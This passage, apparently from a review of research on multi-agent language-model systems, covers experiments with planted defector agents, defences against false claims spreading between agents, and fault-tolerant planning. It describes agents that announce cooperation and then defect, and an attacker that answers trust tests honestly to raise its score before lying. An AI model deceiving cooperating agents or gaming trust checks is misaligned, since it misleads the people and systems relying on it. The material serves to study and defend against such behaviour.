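A joint plan can fail even if nobody adopts a false belief about the world. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* describes an experiment in which four language models play the Stag Hunt. Each player earns 10 if all four hunt the stag. If any player hunts hares instead, those hunting the stag earn nothing. A player hunting hares always earns 3. A player can therefore expect to earn more by hunting the stag only if the chance that all three others will join is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to join.

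Before each of five rounds, every player announced one word. In some games, one player always announced "stag" and then hunted hares. The honest players hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, and between 27 and 43% in the remaining rounds.

The group never caught the stag in these games, but the rules make catching it impossible with even one defector, so the honest players' responses are more informative. Once the defector had shown that it would not cooperate, hunting the stag was a mistake, so most of the fall in stag hunting was sensible. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually kept hunting it and earned an average of 0.45 a round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually gave up and earned 2.42.

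Doubt alone could also break the plan. In games without a planned defector, all four players hunted the stag in 70% of rounds when they could see every message. When the researchers showed each player only two neighbours' messages and told it that the others were hidden, this fell to 5%. When they hid the same messages without saying so, the players cooperated in every round.

This suggests that knowing about the missing messages did more harm than not seeing them. But the instructions that didn't mention the limits also left out the number of players, which may have made the game seem simpler. Even when no messages were hidden, cooperation was 100% with those instructions and 70% with the others, so some of the difference came from the wording. Hiding the limits from agents would be a poor remedy anyway, since they would cooperate just as readily when the unseen player was about to defect.

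These figures come from four 2024 models, and newer ones may respond differently. Later runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same main pattern, but the models' individual behavior was less stable. GPT-4o gave up on the stag permanently in all 27 trials that tested this in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six.

### Blocking claims before others build on them

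Xie and colleagues' defence against spreading errors tracks where each claim came from. It intercepts every message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that the record supports and sends back claims that the record contradicts. If the record does neither, a fast mode forwards the claim with a warning label, a balanced mode checks claims from influential agents, and a strict mode checks every claim.

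The table compares these modes with agents that review their own messages and with AGrail, a guard that accepts or rejects whole messages. The last two columns give the average for each usable result.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Usable result free of the false claim | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 seconds |
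| Provenance, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Provenance, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Provenance, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

The fast mode's 89% is an average over nine combinations of software and attack. In the worst combination, the fast mode kept the claim out of only 58% of final results. The strict mode used 2.7 times as many tokens as the fast mode and did five percentage points better.

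Blocking was essential, because when the system could check claims but not block them, it kept the false claim out of only 3% of results. Rejecting whole messages also stopped many false claims, but it usually stopped the work.

The defence also seems to slow errors rather than eliminate them. In a fully connected group of four, the fast mode reduced β from 0.26 to 0.05 and the share of affected agents from 76% to 17%. With a spectral radius of 3 and a fitted recovery rate of zero, the claim was still above the threshold for spreading, so it might have reached more agents in a longer task.

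A car can't spend two minutes checking a message, but it could attach a short label to each detection giving the sensor and time it came from, so that a receiver can recognise copies.

### Records that explain a belief

A liar could falsify such a label unless the original sender signed it. In the system that Laws and colleagues propose, each agent signs its step together with a digital fingerprint of the previous message, so nobody can secretly change an earlier step. The signatures take negligible time compared with running the language models.

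After a task, an auditor based on GPT-6.1 Sol reads the signed record and names a suspect. In tests, the audit took about three seconds, and its answer included the culprit in 98% of cases, though only 83% when the attack was a corrupted intermediate result. The researchers had told the auditor that an attack had taken place, so the test doesn't show how often it would accuse an honest agent after an ordinary failure. Like revoking a car's certificate, the audit comes too late to save the current plan.

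Li and colleagues want agents to keep a similar record of their own beliefs. For each belief, an agent would store its strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source and how easily someone could manipulate it. A filter would reject large changes based on little evidence. Agreement among other agents would count only as far as their sources were independent, which agents in a cascade need to check.

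In a test on 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a prototype filter reduced unsafe responses from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. The test measured individual responses, so it doesn't show how well the filter would stop a claim from spreading through a group. The filter also adds complexity and can make errors when it translates messages into stored beliefs.

### Adjusting how much each agent counts

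Abedini and colleagues limit a stubborn agent's influence by giving each agent a trust score. The system's owner asks ten questions with known answers, scores the agents on their accuracy, and attaches the scores to their messages. The table shows how many correct answers the attacker overturned, averaged over the different networks:

| Model | No scores | Fixed scores, attacker always lies | Fixed scores, attacker passes the test first | Updated scores, attacker passes the test first |
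|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start, but were worse than no scores when the attacker answered the test questions honestly and lied afterwards. The other agents had instructions to follow the highest scores, so the attacker's good record made its lies more persuasive. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no scores.

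The method needs an owner that everyone accepts and a steady supply of questions whose answers the owner already knows. A company can provide both for its own software agents, but cars from different manufacturers have neither.

### Plans that survive a failed part

Agents can still break promises despite these measures, so the plan may have to allow for that. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which hidden members can replace their own part of a joint action after seeing the plan. The team sees the plan and the outcome, but not who changed what. It judges each plan by the result it would get if the hidden members did as much damage as they could.

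Suppose four robots can move a load in one trip, which is worth 10 if all of them do their part and nothing otherwise. They can also split it into smaller loads, which is worth 7, or 5 if one robot sabotages its part. Splitting the load has the better worst case, 5 instead of 0. But it is worth 3 less whenever all the robots are honest, so it is better on average only if the chance of a saboteur is above 37.5%.

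A run of good outcomes can't show that the single trip is safe. Sun and Wang prove that a plan with a serious weakness and one without it can produce identical records, because a compromised member may not have used its opportunity yet. So the team has to work out from the plan's structure what each member could ruin.

Adding a spare robot often takes fewer resources than other protections. If a plan needs four robots and each does its part 95% of the time, it succeeds 81% of the time. With a fifth robot and a plan that works with any four, it succeeds 98% of the time. If one robot is a saboteur that never does its part, the four-robot plan always fails, but the five-robot plan still succeeds 81% of the time.

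These figures assume that the robots fail independently. If all five rely on the same false report of where the load is, they will all go to the wrong place, and the spare is useless. The fifth robot gives much better protection if it locates the load with its own sensors and the others wait for its reading before they lift.
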